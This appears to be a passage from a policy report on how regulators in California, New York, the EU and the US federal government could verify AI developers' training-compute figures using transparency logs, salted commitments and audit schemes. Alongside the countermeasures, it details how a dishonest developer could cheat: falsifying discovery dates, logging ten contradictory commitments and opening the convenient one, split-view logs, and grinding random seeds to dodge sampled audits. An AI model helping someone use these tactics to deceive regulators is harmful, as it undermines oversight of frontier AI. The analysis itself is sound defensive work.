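The 15-day deadline has the same weakness as a deadline that starts at the end of training, because the developer reports the date from which the days are counted. Suppose engineers discovered an incident on 1 March and the company reported it on 30 March. The company could appear to have met the deadline by claiming that it discovered the incident on or after 15 March. An internal incident log with trustworthy timestamps would make this lie much harder, but the law does not require one.

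A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The state doesn't receive the full text, so an attorney general who asks for it in the fourth year has to trust the company's copy, as the SEC does with redacted contracts.

The legislature recognised that outsiders cannot easily check the 10^26 threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, partly to make them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Any threshold based on computation depends on the developer's own count, so the simplest way to do that may be to require evidence of the count.

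A separate California law covers training data and has no such threshold. According to the legislature's digest of SB 53, developers must post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians. The deadline for existing systems was 1 January 2026. The law applies to the developer in the example, but the documentation concerns data, so a false computation total wouldn't appear in it.

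### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The revision brought the act much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the revision, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and requires the same kinds of public framework and transparency report. Developers file the confidential documents with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

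The differences mostly favour the regulator:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident happened |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer reasonably specifies | Every three months, or as the office agrees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
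| First public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's incident deadline is shorter and harder to manipulate. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has happened, even if nobody at the company has declared one. Investigators could use emails and system alerts to establish when the developer learned those facts.

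New York's office also has more freedom to share information with other regulators. It may pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase may be broad enough to include the AI Office in Brussels, whereas California's law names only bodies within the United States.

New York also has a registration rule with no counterpart in SB 53. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if something material changes, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file or correct false information. The office will publish a list of the companies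 that have filed, so outsiders will be able to notice if a company is missing, but they won't learn anything about its models.

The office could ask for more without new legislation. The act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and a rule requiring developers to file a hash of their training records would probably qualify. The rule would cover only developers above 10^26 operations, so it would exempt the developer in the example, which used less than an eighth of that.

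It is too early to judge compliance in either state. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and California's first official incident report isn't due until 2027. Both states' reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, and neither has to reveal whether a particular developer filed its quarterly summaries.

### The unpublished federal framework

Under Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on a classified test of its hacking ability rather than a computation threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other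 trusted partners. It calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

A developer therefore offers the government the model itself, and the order doesn't mention provenance records. But if government testers received a copy of the weights during early access and recorded its hash, they could later prove which version existed on that date. The order doesn't specify whether they get a copy or only an online connection.

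The framework might settle this, but the administration has kept it secret. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the EU, whose AI Office might want to examine the same models.

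The non-profit Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The published index puts the framework's title, length and claimed date on record. If it had also included a hash of the document, a court or historian could later check that nobody had changed the contents.

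Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a general launch. These events show that the leading developers comply under pressure, but not what, if anything, they have to document.

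### Where the 8×10^24 figure would appear

For the run that ended in September 2026, a developer claiming 8×10^24 would have much less to file than one that admitted the true total:

| Document | Due if the total is 8×10^24 | Due if the total is 1.2×10^25 | Includes the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | Yes, unless open-source | Yes | Yes |
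| EU training-data summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model report under the Code | No | Yes, for signatories | Not necessarily |
| California training-data documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| California and New York frontier filings | No | No | No |
| Federal early access | Depends on hacking ability | Depends on hacking ability | Unknown |

The false figure would therefore appear in only one required document, the EU technical documentation, which the developer wouldn't have to send to any authority until one asked for it. The Sacramento filing in the earlier example was hypothetical, because California doesn't require developers of any size to report a computation total.

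If the Commission first asks for the documentation in October 2028, its first official record of receiving the figure will be dated two years after training. By then the developer will know why the Commission is asking. The Commission could shorten this delay under its existing powers by requesting the documentation as soon as a model goes on the market.

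## What public entries reveal, and what hiding them makes possible

A salt hides the contents of a provenance record, but anyone who reads a public log can still see who signed each entry, when, how often that signer uses the log, and in what order the entries arrived. For an AI developer, these details can amount to a timeline of its training runs. The developer can hide most of them, but the same methods would let a dishonest developer prepare several contradictory records and later reveal whichever suits it.

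### Signing histories in Rekor

Sigstore's certificates expose more than some signers expect. *Privacy in Sigstore* explains that if an engineer logs in with a GitHub account, the certificate contains the account's email address, even if GitHub keeps it private. The post describes a search of Rekor for the writer's own address, which found 112 entries. The software company Chainguard later donated a web page for such searches to the project. In *Chainguard contributes Rekor Search project to Sigstore*, Wadhwa counted 742 entries under her own address.

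Rekor v2 has no search index, but that offers little privacy, because anyone can copy a public log and index it. In October 2025, two Google engineers released a searchable copy of Sigstore's public log on BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. In *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025) suggest using the copy to count how many files people sign each month. A similar query could count one AI developer's entries for each day in August.

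The SCITT standard by Birkholz and colleagues warns that outsiders could compare a log's data with data in neighbouring services to work out the order in which somebody built, signed and uploaded files. They could do this even if the log stores only hashes.

### How quickly outsiders read certificate logs

According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, people can search Certificate Transparency logs for usernames, business relationships and unreleased products.

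Scheitle and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, measured how fast outsiders react to new log entries. They created 11 web addresses with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining logged certificates. Outsiders first looked up each name between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it appeared in a log. One machine then tried 30 network ports on the researchers' servers, probably to find a weakness.

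They also used the logs to guess addresses that weren't in their data. If many sites with a certain ending had addresses starting with "git", they tried "git" on other sites with that ending. They tested 210.7 million guesses and found 18.8 million real addresses, of which 17.7 million were missing from a large existing list.

Certificates contain readable names, whereas a provenance entry would contain a hash, so outsiders would learn less from each one. But the experiment suggests that a developer shouldn't assume nobody will look at its entries.

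### Reading a training run from its checkpoints

Suppose the developer in the running example anchored a model checkpoint every night from 1 July to 30 September 2024. A rival who looks up the signing address finds 92 entries and concludes that the run lasted 92 days. If the rival also knows from a press report that the developer had 2,500 H100 chips, it can estimate the run's total compute with the same calculation an auditor would use. At 40% to 60% utilisation, the total is between 8×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 operations, although the salted hash hides the exact figure.

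The spacing of the entries reveals more. A gap of four nights suggests a crash. If the developer saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of training steps instead of every night, the gaps also show how fast it is training. If entries appear every 24 hours in July and every 16 hours in August, training has become one and a half times as fast, perhaps because the developer added 1,250 chips. When the entries stop, the rival can guess that a launch is coming.

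An unsalted hash also causes a problem for developers that publish their models. According to Sigstore's post, once a signed file becomes public, anyone can link it to the signer's old log entry. A customer who downloads the weights could hash them and discover that the developer had finished the model five months before announcing it.

The pattern that informs the rival is also good evidence for a regulator, because producing 92 plausible checkpoints on 92 separate nights is much harder than writing one false record in October. A developer that hides the pattern from everyone can't use it to support its account.

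### Ways to hide the pattern, and their costs

The developer can sign with a pseudonymous key, one that doesn't carry its name. Sigstore suggests generating a separate key for each purpose, but the developer must then protect the keys and tell the regulator which ones it owns. Registering an account under an invented name is easier, though it may break the login provider's rules, and the provider may still know who the user is. The developer could also use a log that publishes less about signers. According to notes by Sigsum (2022), its entries contain little more than hashes and signatures, although the log's operator sees each signer's public key.

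If the developer uses the same anonymous key every night, outsiders still see 92 entries from one signer, and a single slip connects all of them to the company. Using a new key each night separates the entries, but then nobody can count them without the developer's help. *Speranza* (2023), a proposed system for signing software, is a compromise between the two. The public may be able to link signatures on the same package but not across different packages, while the package repository and the certificate authority may learn who signed. The proposal accepts some loss of transparency in exchange for this privacy.

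Pseudonyms also make monitoring harder. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes software that alerts maintainers to new signatures related to their packages, so they can notice if somebody has compromised their release process. A developer that used a new key every night would have to give such software a list of all those keys, and outsiders without the list couldn't monitor the developer at all.

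*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a format for registers of AI systems and recommends adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule if their timing is sensitive. Its example is a burst of suspension notices, which would reveal an incident before the operator had published anything about it. Our developer could make one entry every night of the year, using a dummy when it has no record to anchor. The rival would then see 365 entries without knowing which 92 anchored real records.

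The developer can't skip a night without drawing attention, and a record written at nine in the morning isn't dated until midnight. The dummies also need to be verifiable. If a dummy is random bytes, a regulator can't distinguish it from a real commitment whose salt the developer claims to have lost. The developer should instead commit to the word "empty" with a fresh salt each time, so it can open every dummy later. Ten years of 32-byte salts take up only about 117 kilobytes.

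The developer can combine its commitments in a Merkle tree and log only the root, which doesn't reveal how many records it covers.

*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposes batching to save space. Certificates that last only a day or so would require nearly 100 log entries in place of one, so the paper proposes logging one root for a whole family of certificates. It also marks the entry as a family, which a developer hiding its activity wouldn't do.

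Batching weakens the evidence of when each record existed. If the developer logs one root for all 92 checkpoints on 30 September, the regulator learns that they existed by then, but not that the developer made them on different nights.

The developer can run a private log and publish only its root each night. Sigstore describes how to run its services privately, but warns that this is a lot of work and that the signer loses outside monitoring. A normal checkpoint also includes the log's size, so the developer would have to leave that out to prevent outsiders from counting new entries.

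The published root still prevents the developer from changing old entries without detection, as long as an auditor eventually reads them. Sigstore's post also describes a less drastic option, in which a public log hides an entry's details but keeps its hash so that proofs still work. Monitors would need to review each redaction, because an attacker could request one to conceal a fraudulent signature.

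### Ten records of one run

On 1 October 2024, the developer prepares surplus commitments by writing ten versions of its computation record, with totals from 6×10^24 to 1.5×10^25 in steps of 10^24. Only the 1.2×10^25 version is true. Staff give each version a matching number of chip-days, salt it and log it that afternoon.

Two years later, the regulator asks for the total. The developer would like to open the version with 8×10^24, but the regulator has invoices for 7,900 megawatt-hours from one of the developer's two electricity suppliers. By the earlier estimate, a run of that size would have used only about 7,200. A run of 9×10^24 would have used about 8,100, so the developer opens that version, which fits the invoices and is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

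As with a single false record, every check succeeds because the commitment is old, unaltered and the same for everyone, so better timestamps or more witnesses wouldn't help. Anchoring should force the developer to choose a figure before it knows the regulator's evidence, but with ten versions in the log, it can choose after seeing that evidence.

The trick is also easy, since a computer can calculate ten hashes almost instantly and OpenTimestamps would date them for free. Preventing it is harder. Todd wrote in a mailing-list exchange about the limits of timestamps that schemes to prove uniqueness need much more engineering and redesign.

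### What the number of entries gives away

If all ten entries in the log have the developer's name and the label "Model 7, training computation", anyone can see that there are ten where one would be enough, even without knowing what the entries contain.

Eskandarian and colleagues use the same idea to find fraudulent certificates with hidden names. Their log shows that a certificate belongs to example.com but hides the rest of the address behind a commitment. The company tells its monitor how many such certificates it has ordered. If it ordered 12 and the log lists 13, one is fraudulent. If the log lists 11, one is missing. This works because the company wants to catch the fraud, so it supplies the correct number. A developer with surplus commitments has the opposite motive, so the regulator needs another way to know how many entries to expect.

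The methods that protect an honest developer's privacy also hide the clue:

| Where the developer puts its ten versions | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Under its name and the same label | Ten entries with the same label |
| Under ten new pseudonymous keys | Ten entries with no visible connection |
| In place of ten nights' dummies | One entry a night, as usual |
| Under one Merkle root | One entry |
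| In a private log | One root a night, as usual |

A regulator could respond by requiring the developer to open every entry it has made, including the dummies. This would expose the ten versions if the regulator can find all the entries and the developer can't excuse itself from opening some of them.

If data-protection rules require an operator to erase personal data, Reilly's design lets it destroy the salt and the original value, leaving a commitment that nobody can open. A dishonest developer could destroy nine of its ten versions and claim that they contained personal data. A computation total isn't personal data, so the regulator should reject that excuse for computation records and treat an entry that the developer can't open as evidence against the developer.

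### One numbered sequence per developer

The regulator could find every entry more easily if each developer had to keep a single numbered sequence. In Reilly's register, each entry contains a number, the hash of the previous entry and the operator's signature. The operator may not delete anything and makes corrections by adding new entries.

Suppose the ten versions are entries 41 to 50, and the one with 9×10^24 operations is entry 44. To use that entry, the developer has to show the regulator the whole sequence. The regulator finds the other nine and asks the developer to open them too. The developer can't quietly remove entry 43, because entry 44 contains its hash. Rivals don't need to see any of this, since the developer could publish only the latest hash every night.

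A dishonest developer has several ways around the rule:

- **It can keep a second sequence**, perhaps through a subsidiary. The regulator should register the first entry of each developer's sequence in advance and accept no records from any other.
- **It can make ten different versions of entry 41**, each following entry 40, and show the regulator only the branch it prefers. This is a split view of the developer's own log. Witnesses would help here, if they signed each new state of the sequence and refused to sign a second branch.
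- **It can stop early**, showing the regulator entries 1 to 44 and hiding the rest. A nightly published hash prevents this, because the regulator can demand the entries that lead to the latest one.
- **It can put all ten versions in one entry**, under a Merkle root. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the shape of the tree. If the computation total must always be the first of four parts, as in the earlier example, the developer can open each root to only one total.

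Bitcoin offers another way to prevent branches. In *Commitments and single-use seals*, Todd imagines a Bitcoin exchange that hides a theft by showing each customer a different list of accounts. Each list shows that customer's balance correctly but understates other people's.

To stop this, the exchange ties each day's list to a particular coin. It spends that coin in a transaction containing a hash that covers the day's list and names the coin it will use the next day. Since nobody can spend the same coin twice, each day can have only one official list. An AI developer could link its records in the same way.

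Everyone has to know which coin started the chain, because otherwise the developer could start several chains. Todd suggests building the first coin's identity into the checking software. For AI developers, the regulator could keep a list of starting coins.

### One entry per declared run

A complete sequence shows the regulator every entry but not how many there should be, so the developer could claim that its ten totals came from ten different runs. A rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to declare each run before starting it and then log exactly one final total for that run. A SCITT service's registration policy could enforce this requirement.

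The developer might try to declare ten runs in advance. But if it claims that all ten took place, their totals add up to 1.05×10^26 operations, about five times what 2,500 chips could do in 92 days at full speed. If it claims to have cancelled nine, the regulator can require a record for each, which should show almost no computation.

Deciding what counts as a run would be harder, because engineers restart training after crashes, try several settings from the same checkpoint and fine-tune finished models. A rule that covered every small experiment would overwhelm the regulator, while a high compute minimum would let a developer split a large run into pieces below it. The regulator could set a modest minimum, such as 10^23 operations, and require developers to report the smaller runs for each model as a combined total.

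### Attestations that a register is complete

A developer can also sign a statement that its register leaves nothing out, which Reilly calls a register completeness attestation. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard, and this version expires in February 2027. It covers AI systems that an organisation has put into use, but the idea would carry over to training runs.

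Under the draft, the operator should publish an attestation at least every three months. It must state:

- which companies, departments and computing environments the register covers;
- how the operator looks for systems that somebody forgot to register;
- the period covered and any gaps the operator knows about;
- the number of active systems and the register's latest hash;
- the role of the person responsible.

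For a training register, the developer might attest on 31 December 2024 that it had carried out three training runs above 10^23 operations at its own and rented data centres, that it had registered all three, and that it had searched its job-scheduling logs for others. If a cloud company's invoice later shows a fourth, the developer can't easily claim that rented chips were outside the register's scope. It has made a specific false statement, which a regulator could penalise if the law allowed it.

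The draft acknowledges that an attestation doesn't detect omissions. It advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence, such as spending and network traffic, and to consider the evidence of completeness weak if an operator relies only on its staff to report systems. A developer could also excuse omissions in advance by listing "some rented capacity" as a known gap. A regulator should therefore set the scope itself and require developers to estimate the size of any gap.

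### Runs that nobody registers

None of these rules can produce an entry for a training run that the developer never mentions. Birkholz and colleagues advise people who rely on a log to accept a signed statement only if they can find a receipt from a log service they trust. This works when the developer needs others to accept the statement. For example, a regulator could refuse to approve a model whose training run isn't registered, much as browsers reject certificates that lack log timestamps.

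But a developer doesn't need a statement about a run it wants to hide. In the earlier example, where it registers 8×10^24 operations and leaves out 3×10^24, it still has a receipt to show for the released model, and the regulator has no reason to ask for another. If the developer trains a model only for internal use, there may be no public release to prompt a regulator to ask for a receipt.

The regulator can limit how much a developer hides by comparing the computation in the register with what the available chips could perform. In a year at 40% utilisation, 2,500 H100s could perform about 3.2×10^25 operations. If the register contains only the run of 8×10^24 operations, roughly three-quarters of the year's capacity is unaccounted for. The developer may have used it to answer customers' requests or run small experiments, and should have usage records showing this. Those records would have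 to account for more than 85% of the unregistered capacity before the regulator could rule out a hidden run of 3×10^24 operations.

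## Publishing the commitment and filing the record

A developer can put the same commitment in a public log and in a regulator's files, so that each makes up for a weakness of the other. An official who alters the filing can't alter the log. If the developer has many log entries, the regulator can tell from the filing which one is official, but readers of the log can't. No current law requires both, so the protocol below is hypothetical.

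### From plan to dispute

1. Before training starts, the developer declares the run to the regulator and receives a run number.
2. It writes down its plan, including the architecture, the data, the initial weights and the computation it expects to use. It salts and hashes each part, then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree whose shape the regulator has fixed. The root is its first commitment.
3. It sends the commitment to a witnessed public log, signing with a pseudonymous key that the regulator has on file. The log returns a receipt, which consists of an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with the witnesses' cosignatures.
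4. Within two business days, it files the commitment and the receipt with the regulator, along with a signed declaration that the record is complete and accurate. It also files either the opening (the plan and its salts) or a promise to keep the opening for ten years.
5. The regulator checks the receipt and asks the log for a consistency proof up to its current checkpoint. If both pass, and the developer hasn't already filed a commitment for this stage of the run, the regulator countersigns. Its signed statement contains the commitment, the run number, the entry's position in the log and the time of filing.
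6. The developer adds a salted hash of the countersigned statement to the log.
7. When training ends, the developer repeats steps 2 to 6 with its final record.
8. In a dispute, the developer opens the relevant part of the record. The regulator or a court recomputes the root and compares it with both the filing and the log.

Step 6 protects against collusion between the agency and the developer. They could destroy the countersigned statement and sign a new one for a different commitment, but the new statement wouldn't match the hash in the log. An auditor who asked them to account for every entry under the developer's key would find one they couldn't explain.

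Step 2 may be difficult in practice because researchers rarely know the final architecture and settings until they have tried some. If they had to commit at the outset, they would commit too early or write something too vague to check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking training in scientific research, addresses this problem by letting researchers experiment freely and post a full specification only for a run they want verified. An AI developer could likewise commit to its plan when the main run begins and log any later change as an amendment.

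Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is harder to plan for because much of the data doesn't exist yet. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, acknowledges this problem. The developer can still fix the initial weights, the software and the tasks in the plan, then log the new data in batches as the model produces it.

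### The 2024 run under the combined design

Suppose these rules had applied in the running example. The developer logs and files its plan on Friday 28 June 2024 and starts training on Monday 1 July. On 1 October, the day after the run ends, its engineers log a commitment to the true total of 1.2×10^25 operations as entry 5,000. They file the receipt with a promise to keep the opening. When the regulator's letter arrives two years later, management would prefer to report a total of 8×10^24.

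If staff write a new record now, its log entry and filing will both date from 2026. If they bribe an official to replace the commitment in the agency's files, log entry 5,000 will still contain the original. To replace both copies, they would need the official, the log operator and enough witnesses to cooperate.

Logging extra commitments doesn't help the developer either. It could have logged ten versions in October 2024 under ten pseudonyms, but only the one it filed has a countersignature. To choose among them later, it would have had to file all ten, and the regulator would have refused nine of them at step 5.

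The combined design also makes it easier to catch a developer that files different totals with regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. Suppose it files entry 5,000 with one agency and entry 5,001 with the other. Both receipts are valid, but the agencies can exchange the two positions without revealing anything about the record. They can then ask the developer why one run has two final entries. To do this, they need a shared name for the run, because each agency will have assigned its own number.

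A novelist who sues the developer in 2026 can use the anchors too. The developer shows the court the countersigned statement and opens only the data inventory. The novelist can then check that this inventory is part of the record filed in 2024, while the computation total stays secret.

If the developer files a false total from the start, both anchors will preserve it. The plan makes this lie slightly harder, because the developer has to choose the false total in June, before it knows how fast the chips will run or how often training will crash. The developer then has to explain any departure from the plan in the final record.

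The developer can also use the filing to reduce what the log reveals. It could file a checkpoint commitment every night but log only one Merkle root at the end of each month, so rivals would see three entries for the 92-day run. The regulator's receipts would still date each checkpoint to the second, and nobody could change the commitments after the month's root was logged. Until then, the nightly dates would depend on the agency alone.

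### The regulator as one of several witnesses

In one variant, the regulator runs a witness for the log. This replaces the consistency check in step 5 and gives the regulator a continuous history of the log with very little work.

Making an honest regulator's cosignature compulsory for everyone would prevent a split view, but a government could then halt the log by switching off one server. A safer option is to count the regulator as one of several witnesses, with a threshold like those described earlier. Regulators in different countries could each run a witness.

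Witnessing the log can't replace the filing. A witness doesn't read the entries, so the regulator wouldn't learn which ones belonged to the developer, and it would have no signed declaration to enforce. The rules should also say that the regulator's cosignature covers only the log's history, in case a developer advertises it as official approval of a model.

### A regulator's log with a published root

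In the other variant, the agency keeps its confidential filings in a Merkle tree and publishes the root every night. A developer still files with one agency, but the receipt now contains an inclusion proof. As with the restricted SCITT log described earlier, an auditor can detect a replaced filing by rebuilding the tree and comparing its root with the published one, even if the developer has thrown away its receipt.

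The public sees a single hash each night. If the agency also publishes the number of entries, which witnesses need in order to check consistency, outsiders could tell when developers were busy. The agency can prevent this by adding the same number of entries every day, using dummy entries to make up the difference.

If the agency published roots only on its own website, it could show different roots to different people. Printing the root in a newspaper, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta did with timestamps, makes this much harder. Witnesses could provide the same protection faster.

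The published root also can't prevent the agency from accepting ten versions of a record from a favoured developer and later producing the most convenient one. An independent body, such as a national audit office, would have to read the complete list periodically.

### Committing before the auditor chooses a sample

Several schemes for verifying AI training also rely on anchored commitments. Repeating a whole run is impractical, so the auditor repeats a few randomly chosen parts and compares the results with what the developer committed to. If a developer fabricated 10% of the run and the auditor checks ten parts, the chance of missing the fraud is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Checking 29 parts reduces it to about 5%. The developer must commit before it knows which parts the auditor will check, or it could run those parts honestly and fabricate the rest.

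Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, address a company that pays an outside provider to train a model. The provider saves the model at regular intervals and, after training, posts one Merkle root for these saved states and another for the final model on a blockchain. The protocol then calculates

seed = H(label || root of final model || root of saved states || later random value),

where the random value is public and appears only after the provider has posted its roots. The seed determines which intervals a committee repeats. In tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, none of the attacks passed, and the system added 14.3% to the computation. It isn't suitable for a secretive developer, because the data and training settings are public and the scheme doesn't protect private data in a dispute.

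SciCheck has the researcher post a root after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The verifier then draws parts of that epoch at random to check, and the researcher can delete the others. Nguyen and colleagues found that if the verifier will check exactly ten parts and all ten have been drawn by the middle of the run, the researcher can fabricate the second half without being caught. They suggest instead deciding separately for each part whether to check it. Their experiments used models with at most 500,000 parameters, and they haven't yet built the ledger.

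A proposal aimed at the largest models appeared in June 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, have the developer publish

H(H(architecture) || root(dataset) || root(initial weights))

on a public ledger before training. The formula has no separate salt, so the architecture file has to be hard to guess. It contains the random seeds for training, which should provide this if they are long and secret.

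During training, the developer publishes a chain of hashes. Leaving out a fixed label, each link is

a_t = H(a_(t−1) || commitment to step t || network tag || t).

The network tag is a keyed hash of the traffic between the machines, recorded by a device that the auditor trusts. Before training, the auditor also commits to a secret seed. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link, which freezes the chain, and only then reveals the seed, which selects the steps to check. This order prevents the developer from predicting the sample and the auditor from adjusting it. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing them all is about 0.004%. If only one step in a run of a million is false, the same number of checks would miss it 99.9% of the time.

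The network device is the most useful part for detecting the false total of 8×10^24. The developer commits in advance to a maximum amount of computation, and each proof adds to a running count that can't exceed it. If the developer ends the published chain at 8×10^24 operations but keeps training, the device will record more exchanges between machines than the chain has steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The scheme doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

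Two other designs rely less on a public ledger. In Shavit's design, chips record hashes of the model's weights at random moments. A chip can keep each hash in its own memory, or send it to a server the verifier trusts and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The developer also gives the verifier hashes of its training records. Later, the developer loads the records into an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, which check the hashes and repeat parts of the training. The verifier never sees the records. This design depends on the verifier receiving the hashes before the developer learns which tests the verifier will run.

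*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) uses a program that runs alongside the training software and issues a signed record for every step. Each record contains the hash of the previous one and the public key for checking the next. The program uses each signing key only once, so someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier records. The developer streams the chain of records to a website that checks it. After the developer has committed to the results of the steps, the program picks some steps at random to repeat. On a model with two billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%. The faster version is secure only if the developer can't alter or imitate the program.

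All of these schemes are vulnerable to repeated attempts, because a cheater who fails can try again and hope for a more favorable sample. SciCheck's ledger keeps every posted specification and its verdict, so readers can see how many attempts came before a success. In *Training Witnesses*, the website allows one attempt for each single-use number and rejects any run that the developer abandons. The run number in the combined design could serve the same purpose, but large runs often crash for reasons unrelated to cheating, so the regulator would need to allow logged restarts.

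### Split views and late commitments

A split view would be especially damaging to a scheme that samples, because it could let the developer commit after seeing the sample. Suppose OVIG used an ordinary log without witnesses instead of a blockchain. The provider could fabricate half of its intervals, wait for the random value, and then ask a dishonest log operator to sign a backdated checkpoint and show it only to the committee.

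The seed depends on the provider's roots, so the provider can change an insignificant digit in one saved state, recalculate the root and see which intervals the new seed selects. If the committee checks ten intervals, the chance that all ten are genuine is 0.5^10, so the provider needs about 1,000 attempts to find a seed that selects only genuine intervals. Each attempt takes a few dozen hashes. Requiring witnesses to cosign and date the checkpoint before the random value appears would prevent this.

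Su and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can alter commitments on the blockchain. That assumption is probably reasonable for a large public blockchain, but it wouldn't carry over to a cheaper log. None of their six stated assumptions deals separately with split views. SciCheck needs the same protection, but its discussion of limitations doesn't mention split views, and the paper leaves the case of a dishonest verifier to future work.

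In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor's signature provides much of the protection against conflicting versions of the finished chain, since a second version would need a second signature. Their formula for the chance of successful cheating allows for a forged signature but not for a ledger that shows different chains to different people. They also describe a variant that audits the run in stages, and say a full proof for it would need an explicit model of the public log and its timing.

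Liu and Sharma treat the verifier as trusted, and none of the four assumptions in their proof covers a website that shows different chains to different visitors. Such a split view is hardly a concern in Shavit's main design, where a single verifier both stores and checks the hashes. If several governments were checking, the developer could give each a different set of hashes. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish their hashed training records, which would expose the discrepancy if everyone used the same witnessed log.

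### Agreements between states

International agreements make the choice of anchor harder, because rival states may have no regulator they all trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Organisations would confidentially declare their computing clusters and what they used them for. Verifiers would then have to establish that the declared uses are accurate and comply with the rules, that the declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses, and that there are no hidden clusters.

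These four goals do not include ensuring that every state receives the same declaration. A state that made separate confidential declarations to two rivals could give them different totals, and the rivals might both be unwilling to show each other what they had received. A log with a witness run by each state would work better here than a filing with any one state. The states could open their records inside jointly secured computers and exchange only the commitments and the results.

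The log still couldn't reveal a hidden cluster. To detect one, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The sensors and network devices would need considerable research first, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

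### Lost records and salts

A developer that loses its salt can't open the commitment, even with the log and the regulator's countersignature. A dishonest developer could therefore avoid opening an inconvenient record by claiming to have lost the salt. Under the rule Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, if the developer can't open an item the auditor has selected, the auditor rejects the run rather than selecting another item. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can make a similar presumption, and that an agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation.

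A regulator should probably adopt the same rule, so that a developer that can't open its commitment is no better off than one that never made one. The declaration in step 4 also lets the regulator penalise a developer for breaking its promise to keep the opening.

The developer can still open the computation total after losing some records. If it has lost the total itself but still has the total's salt, it can hash the 360 plausible totals and find the one that matches, provided it knows the exact format. If it has lost the data inventory, it needs only the inventory's hash. The four hashes in the four-part Merkle tree described earlier take up 128 bytes, so the developer should file them with the regulator along with the root.

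The regulator can also look for losses before a dispute. Suppose it asked for ten random items from a developer's record every year. If a quarter of the record were missing, each request would have a 94% chance of including at least one missing item. The regulator could then find out why while staff and backups were still available.

Filing the salt with the regulator would protect it from loss, but the regulator could then find the total itself by trying the same 360 values. To prevent this, the developer can split the salt between two holders. It chooses a random string, a, of the same length and calculates

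b = salt XOR a,

where XOR gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. For example, if the salt is 1011 and a is 0110, then b is 1101. The regulator keeps a and a notary keeps b. Neither string reveals anything by itself, but XOR-ing them gives back the salt. The developer can protect the record in the same way by filing an encrypted copy and splitting the key. The regulator can't tell whether the encrypted file is genuine until somebody decrypts it, so the rule about failed openings still has to apply.

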